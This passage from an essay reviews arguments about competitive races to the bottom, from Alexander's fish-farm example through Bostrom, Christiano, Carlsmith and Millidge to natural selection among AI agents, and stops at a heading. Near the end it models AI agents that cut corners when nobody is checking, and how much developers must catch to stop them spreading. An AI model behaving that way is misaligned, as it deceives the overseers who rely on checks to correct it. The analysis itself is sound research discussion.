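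Customers also gained from lower prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, only about 3 per cent of what revenue would otherwise have been. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent, but adjusted profit in dollars rose slightly because sales had grown so much. Sacra, an investment research site, calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure. This spending includes more than the cost of serving customers, so the ratio does not show how much Anthropic earns on each sale.

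One quarter's results are not enough to show that competition is driving AI profits to zero. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter came mainly from expensive inputs and a charitable charge, and its revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. The quarter is also weak evidence of lasting profits, because Anthropic had reported its first operating profit only one quarter earlier (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*).

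Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Williams calculates that its yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core of the business plan as using AI to speed up the company's own research, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

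Such commitments resemble a stake in a Tullock contest because the company owes the money whether or not it wins, but the computers will still be useful to somebody if it loses. If demand keeps growing, capacity on long contracts will be cheaper than short-term capacity, and margins should recover. If several companies build similar capacity and equally good models, prices will fall, and customers will get much of what the investors paid for.

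## Races to the bottom

When AI companies overspend on computers, their customers may at least get cheaper models, but some rivalries benefit nobody. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) collected fourteen examples of systems that leave nearly all their participants worse off, from arms races to the pursuit of college degrees, and argued that they share a pattern.

Rivals compete for something such as sales, territory or rank, and one finds that it can gain ground by sacrificing something else it values. The others must then make the same sacrifice or lose their place. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but they no longer have what they sacrificed. Alexander calls the force behind this Moloch, after a poem by Allen Ginsberg that borrows the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice. He expects these races to continue until the rivals have nothing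 left to trade away.

The economist Robert Frank had already written about "positional arms races", as a reader noted in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a reply to the essay. In Frank's example, universities bid against each other for whatever will raise their rank. Only a few can be near the top, so much of the spending cancels out.

### The fish farms

Alexander's central example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. He first used it in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique of libertarianism that he reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. If nobody treats the waste, all the farms earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700.

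Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 and the others earn $699. They notice, and some of them do the same. If k farms have their filters off, a farm that runs its filter earns 700 − k dollars and a farm that doesn't earns 1,000 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | none in this group |
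| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | none in this group | $0 |

Suppose 1,000 farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 before paying $300 to run a filter, and each unfiltered farm's waste costs every farm $1. An owner who switches off a filter gains $299, however many others have done the same. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together lose $700. Once more than 300 farms have stopped filtering, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. When 400 have stopped, each polluter earns $600 but would earn only $301 after switching the filter back on.

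A voluntary pact has the same weakness, because an owner who stays out while everyone else complies earns $999. Dividing the lake into private plots does not help either, since waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for someone to take charge of the lake and force every farm to filter.

### Dilemmas and selection

The fish farms are a thousand-player version of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the original, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept quiet. The lake can fill with waste even if the same thousand owners stay in business throughout, as long as each of them wants the extra $299.

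Several of Alexander's other examples work this way. Countries buy weapons because their neighbours do. Families take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up in the houses they would have had anyway. Local governments cut taxes to attract businesses from one another.

Other examples depend on selection. Alexander imagines rats that settle an empty island and have time to make art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. If the two groups start equal in size and the sect multiplies 5 per cent faster per generation, artists make up less than 1 per cent of the rats after a hundred generations, even if no artist changes its mind. Cancer also depends on selection, because cells do not make choices and the ones that divide fastest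 leave more descendants.

Competition could lower wages in the garment industry in two ways. Some owners may cut wages reluctantly to match their rivals. Others may refuse and go bankrupt, leaving the trade to people who never minded paying little.

Alexander introduces the problem with an imaginary country that fits neither description. Everyone there must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anybody who refuses or objects. If all the citizens stopped at once, none would have a reason to start again, so they need only a trustworthy signal to stop together. The fish farmers need continuing enforcement, because cheating is most profitable when everyone else is honest.

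Enforcement would benefit every fish farmer, but the rats that gave up art would lose their advantage if someone enforced a limit on foraging. Joe Carlsmith has criticized the essay for treating these two problems as one.

### What holds the process back

Alexander names four things that have so far kept such races from reaching the bottom, and thinks technology could weaken all of them. One is an excess of resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more than they can eat until they multiply. Alexander believes humanity is living through a similar windfall, a period he and Hanson call the dreamtime. Minds that could copy themselves would use up the windfall much faster than humans can by having children.

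Physical limits also restrain races to the bottom. Even a ruthless owner has a reason to give slaves food and sleep, because they do little work without them. Stimulants and tracking devices would loosen this limit, and robots would remove it. Alexander relies on the historian John Moes, who argued that the brutal slavery of the American South was less profitable than older systems in which slaves could earn wages and buy their freedom. The blogger Artir disputes this in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, citing work by Robert Fogel and others who found Southern slavery economically efficient. If they are right, physical limits restrained cruelty less than Alexander thought, and slavery ended because people opposed it.

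Companies also need to please their customers and workers. An Ethiopian coffee plantation loses its American buyers if it sells bad coffee, and loses workers to other employers if it treats them too badly. But this protects customers and workers only from harms they know about and can refuse. It fails if growers start using a toxic pesticide unknown to buyers, if a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, or if a robot can pick the coffee. Elections protect voters in a similar way, and Alexander fears that better propaganda will let politicians win without serving them.

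Artir replies that laboratories and lawsuits would eventually expose the pesticide, and that customers who cared enough could pay extra for hand-picked coffee. Exposure works only if detection methods keep up with efforts to hide the pesticide. Demand for hand-picked coffee would preserve the pickers' jobs, but the pickers would then depend on their customers' generosity.

Alexander has most hope for coordination, meaning agreements that someone can enforce. Governments enforce such agreements, and so do students who shun classmates who cheat. The internet makes it easier to organize, but it also supports markets that no authority can trace or close, and a superintelligent machine could be strong enough to ignore any agreement. Coordination can also serve narrow interests. One reader told Armstrong that the American food industry had successfully lobbied for laws against filming how farms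 treat animals, and Armstrong replied that those laws were an example of coordination. Politicians and officials also compete for votes and promotion, so the people who are supposed to stop a race may be in one. Alexander concludes that only a single authority over everything, one that shares human values, could stop these races for good.

### How perfect is competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that the world does not look the way Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* implies. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Most countries spend a modest share of their income on defence, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Scientists have publicly challenged poor statistical methods, and standards have improved.

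Mowshowitz's follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, explains this. A perfectly competitive market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete information and no transport costs. Together these conditions force the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, leaving sellers nothing to spare for any other purpose. If even one condition fails, the price can stay higher. Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything of value. Since much of value remains, he infers that competition is imperfect.

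This is convincing about markets today, but many of Alexander's traps do not require perfect competition. Two countries are enough for an arms race, and a fish farmer gains $299 by cheating even if no new farm can enter the lake.

Perfect competition does not always make workers poor. If the number of workers is fixed, employers who compete for them bid wages up to what one more worker would add to output. Mowshowitz predicts subsistence wages under perfect competition because he assumes that labour could never run short, which is close to assuming that employers can copy workers.

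Mowshowitz also describes markets in which sellers do even worse, which he calls "super-perfect" competition. Too many firms enter, hoping to dominate the market later, and they cannot leave cheaply. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times in the past, airlines. A baker who has spent $200,000 on a bakery that nobody will buy may keep it open to earn $5,000 a year, although the money could have earned $16,000 a year elsewhere.

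He argues, however, that a system without any surplus does not last. People with nothing to spare stop maintaining infrastructure, raising children and defending shared rules. The next serious threat then destroys the system, and a new one begins. This is a reason to think extreme poverty is unstable, but not that wealth is permanent. The Black Death made English workers richer, yet by 1630 their wages were back at the level of 1300.

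Mowshowitz limits his optimism to the near term. A more advanced and static world might no longer suffer the shocks that break up bad systems, which he thinks would make the danger much greater. He also concedes that humanity's past success offers no protection against artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

### Contracts among partly selfish people

In the Nintil essay, Artir thinks Alexander misjudges people as well as markets. Artir argues that much of Alexander's pessimism is unwarranted if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish, and if they can build institutions.

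The fish farms are a hard test of this claim. Suppose an owner values each dollar a neighbour earns at 5 cents. Running a filter costs the owner $299 and gives the other farms $999, which the owner values at about $50. Filtering is worthwhile only for an owner who values a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of owners always filter and the rest never do. The 50 who filter each lose $250 a month while the others each earn $50, so those who filter go out of business first.

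Institutions make more difference. Artir proposes a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign it, after which a court fines anyone who cheats. An owner can no longer earn $999 by staying out, because if anyone refuses to sign, the contract doesn't take effect and there is no profit. The fine has to exceed $299 a month if inspectors catch every cheat, or $2,990 if they catch one in ten.

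But this contract gives every owner a veto. Artir recognizes that a stubborn owner might demand payment for signing. If that owner demanded $100 a month from each of the others, the holdout would make $100,600 a month and everyone else would make $600. A contract that needed only 900 signatures would remove the veto, but the signers would earn $600 each while the hundred who didn't sign earned $900. Artir leaves such disputes to the courts, which would have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake.

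Artir also points out that people usually deal with the same partners repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose all the owners will stop filtering for good as soon as anyone cheats. A cheat then earns $999 once and nothing afterwards, instead of $700 every month. This threat deters anyone who values a dollar next month at more than about 30 cents today, but with a thousand farms, a single careless owner could ruin everybody. Repetition works better in small groups whose members can identify a cheat and punish only that person.

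The history of fishing partly supports both writers. Alexander's FAQ cites the cod fishery off Canada, where crews kept fishing after warnings of collapse because they expected rivals to take whatever they left. That fishery did collapse, while fisheries with government quotas have done much better. A reader of the Nintil essay described the Port Lameron Harbour fishery, where local crews claim eleven miles of coast and defend it against outsiders. The reader observed that this is still coercion, even without a government.

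Artir has better evidence about competition between governments. Studies cited in the essay found no race to the bottom in pollution control or environmental certification, though another found signs of one in laws that protect employees. Artir argues that if such races always ran to the end, the whole world would have low taxes and light regulation, like Hong Kong.

Artir suggests that laws could restrain copied people as they restrain people now, but does not claim to have solved the problem of uploads or superintelligent machines. Such laws would have to be in force before large-scale copying began. Otherwise the most generous uploads might be in the same position as the 50 generous fish farmers.

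### Competition between groups

If a race to the bottom weakens a whole group, a rival group may defeat it. Alexander examined this possibility in *Studies On Slack* (2020). Biologists call it *group selection* when a trait spreads because groups whose members have it do better than other groups.

Group selection often fails. Alexander imagines a planet where, once in an eon, a solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. A shield raises an animal's food needs by 1 per cent. If this makes shielded animals multiply 1 per cent more slowly, and half the population starts out shielded, only about one animal in 23,000 still has a shield after a thousand generations. The next flare then kills almost the whole species, although shielding every animal would have required only 1 per cent more food.

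He also describes an experiment in which scientists tried to breed insects that would limit their own numbers. The scientists killed off any subpopulation that grew too large and gave better conditions to those that stayed small. The insects evolved to eat each other's young rather than to have fewer, which kept the population down while leaving room for their own offspring.

According to Alexander, group selection can work when a group has rules that bind its members and competes with groups that have different rules. The human body is an example. A cancer cell multiplies faster than its neighbours, but people whose genes suppress cancer have more descendants, so evolution has produced an immune system that attacks cancer cells. Firms and countries also have rules and can punish people who break them.

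Suppose there are many fish-farming lakes, and only some have an inspector. Farms in the inspected lakes earn $700 a month and the rest earn nothing, so owners from the inspected lakes can buy the other farms and install inspectors there. Cooperation based on goodwill alone would not spread this way, because one owner who stopped cooperating could start its collapse.

Alexander also cites the American retailer Sears, whose chief executive, Eddie Lampert, reorganized it into departments that competed and traded with one another. The result was disastrous, and Sears lost ground to companies whose departments worked together. This is weak evidence because it is a single case and Sears had other problems, but it fits the idea that too much competition inside a group can hurt the group.

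Competition between groups protects a value only if the value makes a group stronger. Armstrong suggested that competition may leave some of what people care about, because the most competitive mixture may include it. If the best strategy for a political party is 80 per cent fluff and 20 per cent substance, rivalry pushes parties towards that mixture and no further. A reader answered that this is less likely to work out for humanity as a whole, since societies that keep some slack could be defeated by societies focused on conquest. Armstrong replied that a ruthlessly efficient society would also have to be highly coordinated, which might push it in other directions.

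Competition between groups also protects less as the groups merge, which Hanson thinks is happening to the world's cultures.

### When protection from competition pays

*Studies On Slack* mainly argues that some relief from competition can make a group more successful in the long run. Alexander uses "slack" for any such relief, not only for freedom in spending a surplus.

He imagines eyeless animals that could evolve an eye in three steps. Each part of the eye raises an animal's food needs by 1 per cent, and none is useful without the other two. If the fittest animal always wins, animals with only one part die out before their descendants can acquire the rest. If luck matters more, perhaps because a disaster has left plenty of empty land, some of their lines survive long enough for the whole eye to appear. Some competition is still necessary, because without it animals with eyes would have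 no advantage and eyes would not spread.

Alexander sees the same balance in the history of the car industry. After the Second World War, high tariffs gave Japanese firms such as Toyota time to develop their own methods. American tariffs were low enough for these firms to sell their cars in the United States, which eventually forced American companies to improve. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor. But protection can also preserve bad habits, as it did in the Indian textile plants whose owners ignored cheap improvements for years. Xerox, which long had a monopoly on photocopiers, invented much of the modern personal computer but was not the first to bring one to market.

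Unlike evolution, people can also raise money against future profits. An inventor who needs ten years and $10 million to develop a new source of energy can offer investors a share of the profits in return for the money. Agents that can plan and borrow therefore need less protection to get through an unprofitable stage.

These examples do not show that competition leaves room for things with no competitive use. A university that gives a researcher ten years to work on a difficult problem expects fame in return, so the researcher's freedom is an investment. One reader of the essay pointed out that a selfish researcher with a secure job would spend the time playing video games. Universities cannot always tell in advance who will do this, so those that want original research have to tolerate some idleness. If they could predict who would succeed, they could offer secure jobs only to those researchers.

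## Whether competition removes what people value

A university that tolerates some idle researchers can outlast its rivals if its other researchers bring it fame. In 2004 Bostrom asked what would happen to things that people value for their own sake but that bring no competitive advantage. He described two futures, without predicting either, in which technology keeps advancing while most of what makes life worth living disappears. He wanted to undermine the belief that evolution will keep producing things people care about because it produced minds and culture.

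Singing survived in the full valley because it used no grain. Competition likewise threatens consciousness, play and friendship only if agents without them can do the same work with fewer resources.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. Uploads then start to hire abilities instead of keeping their own. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to phrase a thought. Eventually it might pay an executive module to study its goals and make its decisions.

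Suppose a complete upload costs $2 an hour to run, and a stripped-down competitor that rents its arithmetic and language abilities does the same work for $1.80. Once free entry pushes pay down to $1.80 an hour, the complete upload loses 20 cents an hour. It can continue only if it has savings or other income, like a person today who knits cardigans for pleasure.

Competition could eliminate consciousness without anyone intending it. If the most efficient unit turns out to be a single module, or a vast colony of modules, there may be no work left for humanlike minds. Bostrom compares such structures to companies and states, which most people think feel nothing themselves and matter only because they serve people. A world that contained nothing else could be rich and technologically advanced but have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom thinks a conscious upload would matter as much as a conscious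 human, so he is not objecting to machines as such.

Modules might work well together only if engineers tailored them to each other, in which case the most efficient bundle could resemble a whole mind. Economists similarly explain the size of firms by arguing that a firm keeps a job in-house when arranging for outsiders to do it would cost more. Bostrom accepts that bundles resembling whole minds could be the most efficient but sees no reason to count on it. Human-sized bundles may be best only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data to other brains. It is also possible that any system able to plan and monitor itself is conscious, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without removing those abilities.

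In the other future, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but their lives are bleak. People enjoy humour, games, art, love and conversation because a taste for these helped their ancestors. In a different economy, the fittest workers might do nothing but drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Leisure could be expensive there. In Hanson's example, daily rest triples the cost of an em's working hour.

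### Play as a signal of quality

Humans danced and told jokes long before they were rich, so wealth alone does not explain why they do so. Some evolutionary theorists regard such behaviour as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, so a peahen that prefers large tails tends to get a fit mate. Poetry, sport and lavish parties may advertise intelligence, health or wealth in the same way. If future agents also need to advertise their qualities, such activities might survive because they help agents compete.

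Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads that copy themselves do not need. Uploads may also have more efficient ways to prove their quality. Professional lenders already check a customer's bank statements instead of judging wealth by the customer's watch, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. If an inspection takes a minute, an upload that spends a day writing an impressive poem instead falls nearly a day's work behind rivals that choose inspection.

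Any displays that survived might be worthless in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by destroying large amounts of their own wealth in public. Gang violence can also be a costly signal.

These doubts concern play as an advertisement. Play also helps animals and people explore and learn, which an audit cannot do for them. But a future agent might learn more efficiently by a method it does not enjoy.

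### When a smaller share means less

Agents who spend money on what they value can keep getting richer even as others outgrow them and their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose investors and spenders start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year. The investors reinvest all their earnings, while the spenders use a fifth of theirs for things they value, so the spenders' wealth grows at only 4 per cent a year.

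| Years | Investors' wealth (start = 1) | Spenders' wealth (start = 1) | Spenders' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 132 | 51 | 28 per cent |
| 200 | 17,000 | 2,600 | 13 per cent |
| 500 | 39 billion | 330 million | 0.8 per cent |

After t years the spenders' share is 1/(1 + (1.05/1.04)^t). The share depends on how large the gap in growth is and how long it lasts. If the spenders grew at 4.99 per cent instead of 4, their share would take about 10,000 years to fall to 28 per cent.

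By the hundredth year, the spenders are using the equivalent of about half their original fortune each year for things they value. They become worse off in absolute terms only if something they need, such as land, depends on their share of total wealth rather than the amount they have. Suppose the price of land rises in step with total wealth and both groups spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting it. After a century the spenders can afford 28 per cent of the land, compared with half at the start, although they are 51 times as rich. If they had owned their land and never sold it, they would still have half.

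Safety also depends on relative wealth. If defenders need at least a tenth of their attackers' wealth to hold out, the spenders are safe for about 240 years. If they need only a thousandth, which is a hundred times less, they are safe for about 720 years, only three times as long.

Owners can also lose their property without a war, because a much richer group may persuade governments to change the law in its favour. Bostrom gives two more reasons why a free market might not protect worthwhile lives. The values of the spenders or their children may change, and people who want such lives to exist may each leave the cost to somebody else. If preserving a way of life costs $100,000 and a million people would each gain $1 from it, the total benefit is ten times the cost, but nobody gains by paying alone.

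Rivals that grow faster could make people richer by trading with them, even if those rivals are robots that feel nothing. They become a threat when they take over the places and resources that valued lives depend on, or when they claim unowned resources first.

### Competing now and spending later

The spenders could keep their half by waiting. If they reinvested everything for 500 years, they would have about 120 times as much as the table shows, to spend as they liked. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), introduced the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a name borrowed from game theory, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever their competitors do and use what they gain differently. Under this assumption, if people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals control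 1 per cent, people should expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-term future.

Bostrom had expected similar behaviour and counted it as a loss. Groups that foresaw defeat might give up worthwhile activities before any rival forced them to. They might also have to suppress their inclinations for ever, and waiting preserves what people value only if the contest eventually ends.

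Carl Shulman, who has written on the long-term future of AI, argued that competition would end in space. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, which must carry a lot of information about navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to create happy lives once expansion is over might increase that information by a billionth. Since data is a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth.

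At that rate, a probe that travelled ten billion light years would finish a hundredth of a light year behind its rival. Random events such as collisions with meteorites would matter far more. In an infinite universe the gap would keep growing, and the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how much either civilization can claim.

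Shulman's civilization would also copy some of the waste in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, burning resources for speed as long as this increased the amount it could finally turn into happy lives. As fewer galaxies remained unclaimed, burning would gain it less, and it would have no reason to burn the last ones. Hanson agreed that this strategy could work for colonists who controlled a large part of the original frontier, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

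His estimate applies to values that an agent can store as data and act on later. But many people want good lives for themselves and their children now, and cannot wait billions of years for them. Christiano suggested applying the assumption only to people's preferences about the long term, so that impatience would reduce their influence only once. That reduction could still be large. If people and rival AI systems started with equal resources, and people spent nine-tenths of theirs before the contest began, people could expect only 9 per cent of the long-term future.

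People would also need AI systems to compete on their behalf, because they could not follow the best strategies themselves. The writer Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its owner will also respect the owner's mistakes, which rival systems would exploit. Christiano replied that the owner could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence for the owner to use later and to keep the owner in control of it. This assumes the AI is aligned well enough to interpret such an instruction correctly.

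### Harmful races and unequal contests

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk considers what could go wrong even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. He thinks that human workers could not compete with advanced AI, but that human values might. Parents who are poor fighters can still protect their children by hiring a guard, whose strength then serves the parents' values. The danger is that guards who serve good values might lose to guards who serve other values.

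Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Carlsmith distinguishes races that every competitor would like to stop from contests in which one side's values give it an advantage.

A contest for an empty galaxy illustrates the difference. Two civilizations each own half of a nearby galaxy, and they divide the empty one in proportion to what each burns to reach it. This is a Tullock contest with two players and a prize of one galaxy, so each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They split the new galaxy evenly and end with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it evenly without burning anything, each would have had a whole galaxy.

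Now suppose one of them has power-maximizing values and cares only about gaining territory, so it burns everything it owns. The other civilization then does best by burning 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new one and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. If it also burned everything, it would win half of the new galaxy but be worse off, with only 0.5 in total, because it values what it would have to burn.

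The two might still reach a bargain. The power maximizer would win 71 per cent of the new galaxy by burning everything it has, so it should accept an offer of 75 per cent. The other civilization would then have 0.75 galaxies in total, compared with 0.59 without a bargain. But the power maximizer would own 1.25 galaxies and could burn them in the next contest. Carlsmith describes a rival that is even harder to bargain with because it wants to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake and would refuse to save any. He and Shulman both call such agents "locusts", though Carlsmith came to regret the word because it implies that they are pests.

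How much agents with good values would lose depends on whether burning more resources wins more territory. A ship that travels a billion light years at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 9 million years before one that travels at 99 per cent, and needs about 3.5 times as much energy. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent takes over three times as much energy but saves only 0.9 million years. Extra speed therefore soon stops being worth the energy, though extra ships might still help. Defence also matters, because a civilization that can hold a galaxy with few resources does not have to match its rival's arsenal. Carlsmith is sceptical of confident claims that defence would have the advantage in space.

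He lists several other ways in which strategy stealing could fail. An agent that refuses on moral grounds to lie or steal cannot copy a rival that does both. A winning strategy might also require suffering or tyranny, which one side regards as terrible and the other does not mind. Good values may include a duty to protect biological humans, who need air and food and can catch diseases. An enemy could threaten to release a virus, which AI systems with nobody to protect could ignore. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and agents that act without much reflection may get ahead of those that stop to think.

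Concern about catastrophe can be a disadvantage too. One critic of the assumption describes a game between a cautious player and a reckless one. The cautious player values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. The reckless player values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each in turn may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of causing the disaster. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

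The cautious player moves first. If it passes, the reckless player will press the button, because a 60 per cent chance of victory is better than a 50 per cent chance. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to the cautious player. Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so the cautious player surrenders and the reckless player wins without taking any risk. Both players can press the button equally easily, but the cautious player has more to lose from a disaster.

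Carlsmith admits that he makes the assumption look weak by choosing which rivals good values face. An agent with bad values might also have moral constraints or vulnerable dependants. Good values need only compete with the rivals that actually arise, not with every imaginable one. He adds that the success of liberal societies over the past century is limited evidence that good values compete well, because people have tried only a few of the possible political systems.

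### Whether values and competition will separate

An agent that does not care what its successors want can save the resources needed to check them. This possible advantage is central to a debate about whether competition will keep shaping values once machines do most of the thinking.

Some people expect competition to stop removing what they value, because digital minds could pass on their traits exactly. If AI systems could also build improved successors that shared their goals, every sufficiently patient agent could compete equally well, whatever it wanted.

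Their opponents reply that to keep up with rivals, agents will have to build new kinds of minds as well as copy themselves, and it may be hard to verify what a new kind of mind wants. Bostrom notes that even perfectly copied uploads could change in unexpected ways when they learned, gained new abilities or combined modules from different minds. As a safeguard, an upload could copy itself before a change and give the copy the power to reverse it, but such checks would slow the upload down.

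As with religious groups, how fast an agent's values spread depends on the number of successors it has multiplied by the fraction that keep its values. Suppose a careful agent checks its work and produces 1.9 successors in each round, all with its values. A hasty agent produces two, of which 90 per cent keep its values. After twenty rounds, about 376,000 agents have the careful agent's values and 127,000 have the hasty agent's. But the hasty agent also has about 921,000 descendants with other values, so the careful agent's descendants make up 26 per cent of the total.

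If 99 per cent of the hasty agent's successors kept its values, those values would spread faster than the careful agent's. Selection therefore favours some accuracy in passing on values, but not necessarily as much as possible. Countries often lost control of the colonies they founded, but some of those colonies became powerful and spread their founders' influence.

Agents gain most from haste when there is new territory or technology to exploit. Once every resource has an owner, the average lineage can only replace itself, and lineages that keep their values lose less by being careful. Shulman's limit on the reachable universe therefore makes a lasting separation more plausible, but only after agents have claimed most of the resources. A singleton might end the contest sooner, although its own parts could still compete.

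Christiano hopes for a partial separation much earlier. Two rivals could have AI systems earn money for them and keep them safe while the rivals take their time deciding what they want. He sees persuasion as the main difficulty, because people need to hear each other's arguments to make good decisions, but each side can also use those exchanges to manipulate the other. He also thinks competition is a useful check, because people with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose influence. If AI systems protected everyone's resources regardless of how well the owners reasoned, some people might devote huge fortunes to projects that made no sense.

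### Competition as a source of cooperation

The argument so far has treated competition as a threat to good values, but in a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge argues that competition also created them. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, so affection and friendship helped people survive. Anger at cheats made cooperation last, and curiosity and play helped people learn. On this account, human values developed under severe competition, and long freedom from it tends to make values drift randomly rather than improve.

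Millidge also denies that competition makes everything alike. Plankton live close to subsistence in a fairly uniform ocean, yet have evolved into many different forms. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others benefit from specializing in exploiting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

The table of investors and spenders is based on a constant gap between their growth rates. If the gap instead shrank as investors became more common, and closed when they held 80 per cent of the wealth, the spenders would keep 20 per cent indefinitely. A shrinking gap would protect the spenders only if the investors' success created openings for them, and not just for other investors with a different strategy.

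For cooperation to evolve, agents need roughly equal power and something to gain from working together. They must be able to communicate, remember how others behaved and punish cheating. Millidge adds that it must also be too difficult for them to calculate the best action every time. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out exactly when they would get away with stealing.

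AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could exchange thoughts directly, remember every past dealing and inspect each other's code for signs of deception. An AI could also delegate to copies of itself, while a ruler has to rely on generals and officials who may have their own ambitions. Millidge thinks these advantages could let many minds combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals. The larger minds would have an equivalent of cancer if some of their parts multiplied at the expense of the whole.

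But the same abilities could make human-like values unnecessary. Agents would not need trust if they could read each other's minds, or rules if they could calculate every consequence. One commenter objected that cooperating for gain is not friendship. People change a useful habit as soon as it stops being useful, and a strategic AI could abandon its allies just as easily. Humans, by contrast, evolved to care about their friends even when they gain nothing from it.

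Another commenter pointed out that companies keep agreements and build reputations, but that a world with only companies would be dead. Humans also cooperate with each other while treating weaker animals badly. Someone defending the talk accepted in reply that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out and need not produce the values people admire. They claimed only that competition can produce good values and has done so at least once.

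Millidge suggests giving as many AI systems as possible shared values that suit people, so that they would band together against the few that lacked them. Such a coalition works only while its members are stronger together than the agent they oppose. An agent with three times the resources of each of its ten neighbours is weaker than four of them combined, but if its resources grow at 5 per cent a year and theirs at 4, it will be stronger than all ten together after about 126 years.

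## Natural selection among AI agents

Millidge's coalition of well-disposed AI systems would fail if systems without its values multiplied faster than its members. Uploads do not yet exist, but people already copy, modify and discard AI systems in large numbers, so selection may already influence which kinds become common. Researchers disagree about which traits selection will favour and whether people will keep control of it.

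### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal multiplication. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents will meet all three. Companies, armies and individuals adapt AI to different jobs, which creates variation. Inheritance occurs because developers often make a new system by changing an old one, and even a system trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Multiplication is unequal because people copy and imitate the systems that serve them best.

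Natural selection doesn't require biological reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer was slow and insecure, so people stopped using it, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. AI could evolve much faster than animals because its generations can be far shorter. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary add that AI could pass on traits acquired during use and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

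The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change in average = effect of unequal multiplication + average change between parents and offspring

Suppose half of all AI agents cut corners when nobody is checking, and this saves so much that they get three copies for every two that honest agents get. This difference alone raises their share from 50 to 60 per cent in one round. If developers then find and correct a fifth of the new corner-cutters each round, the share ends the first round at 48 per cent and eventually settles at 40 per cent. If they correct more than a third each round, the trait dies out. Much of the dispute about AI concerns how much agents gain from misbehaviour and how much of it people catch.

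### Why selfish systems might spread

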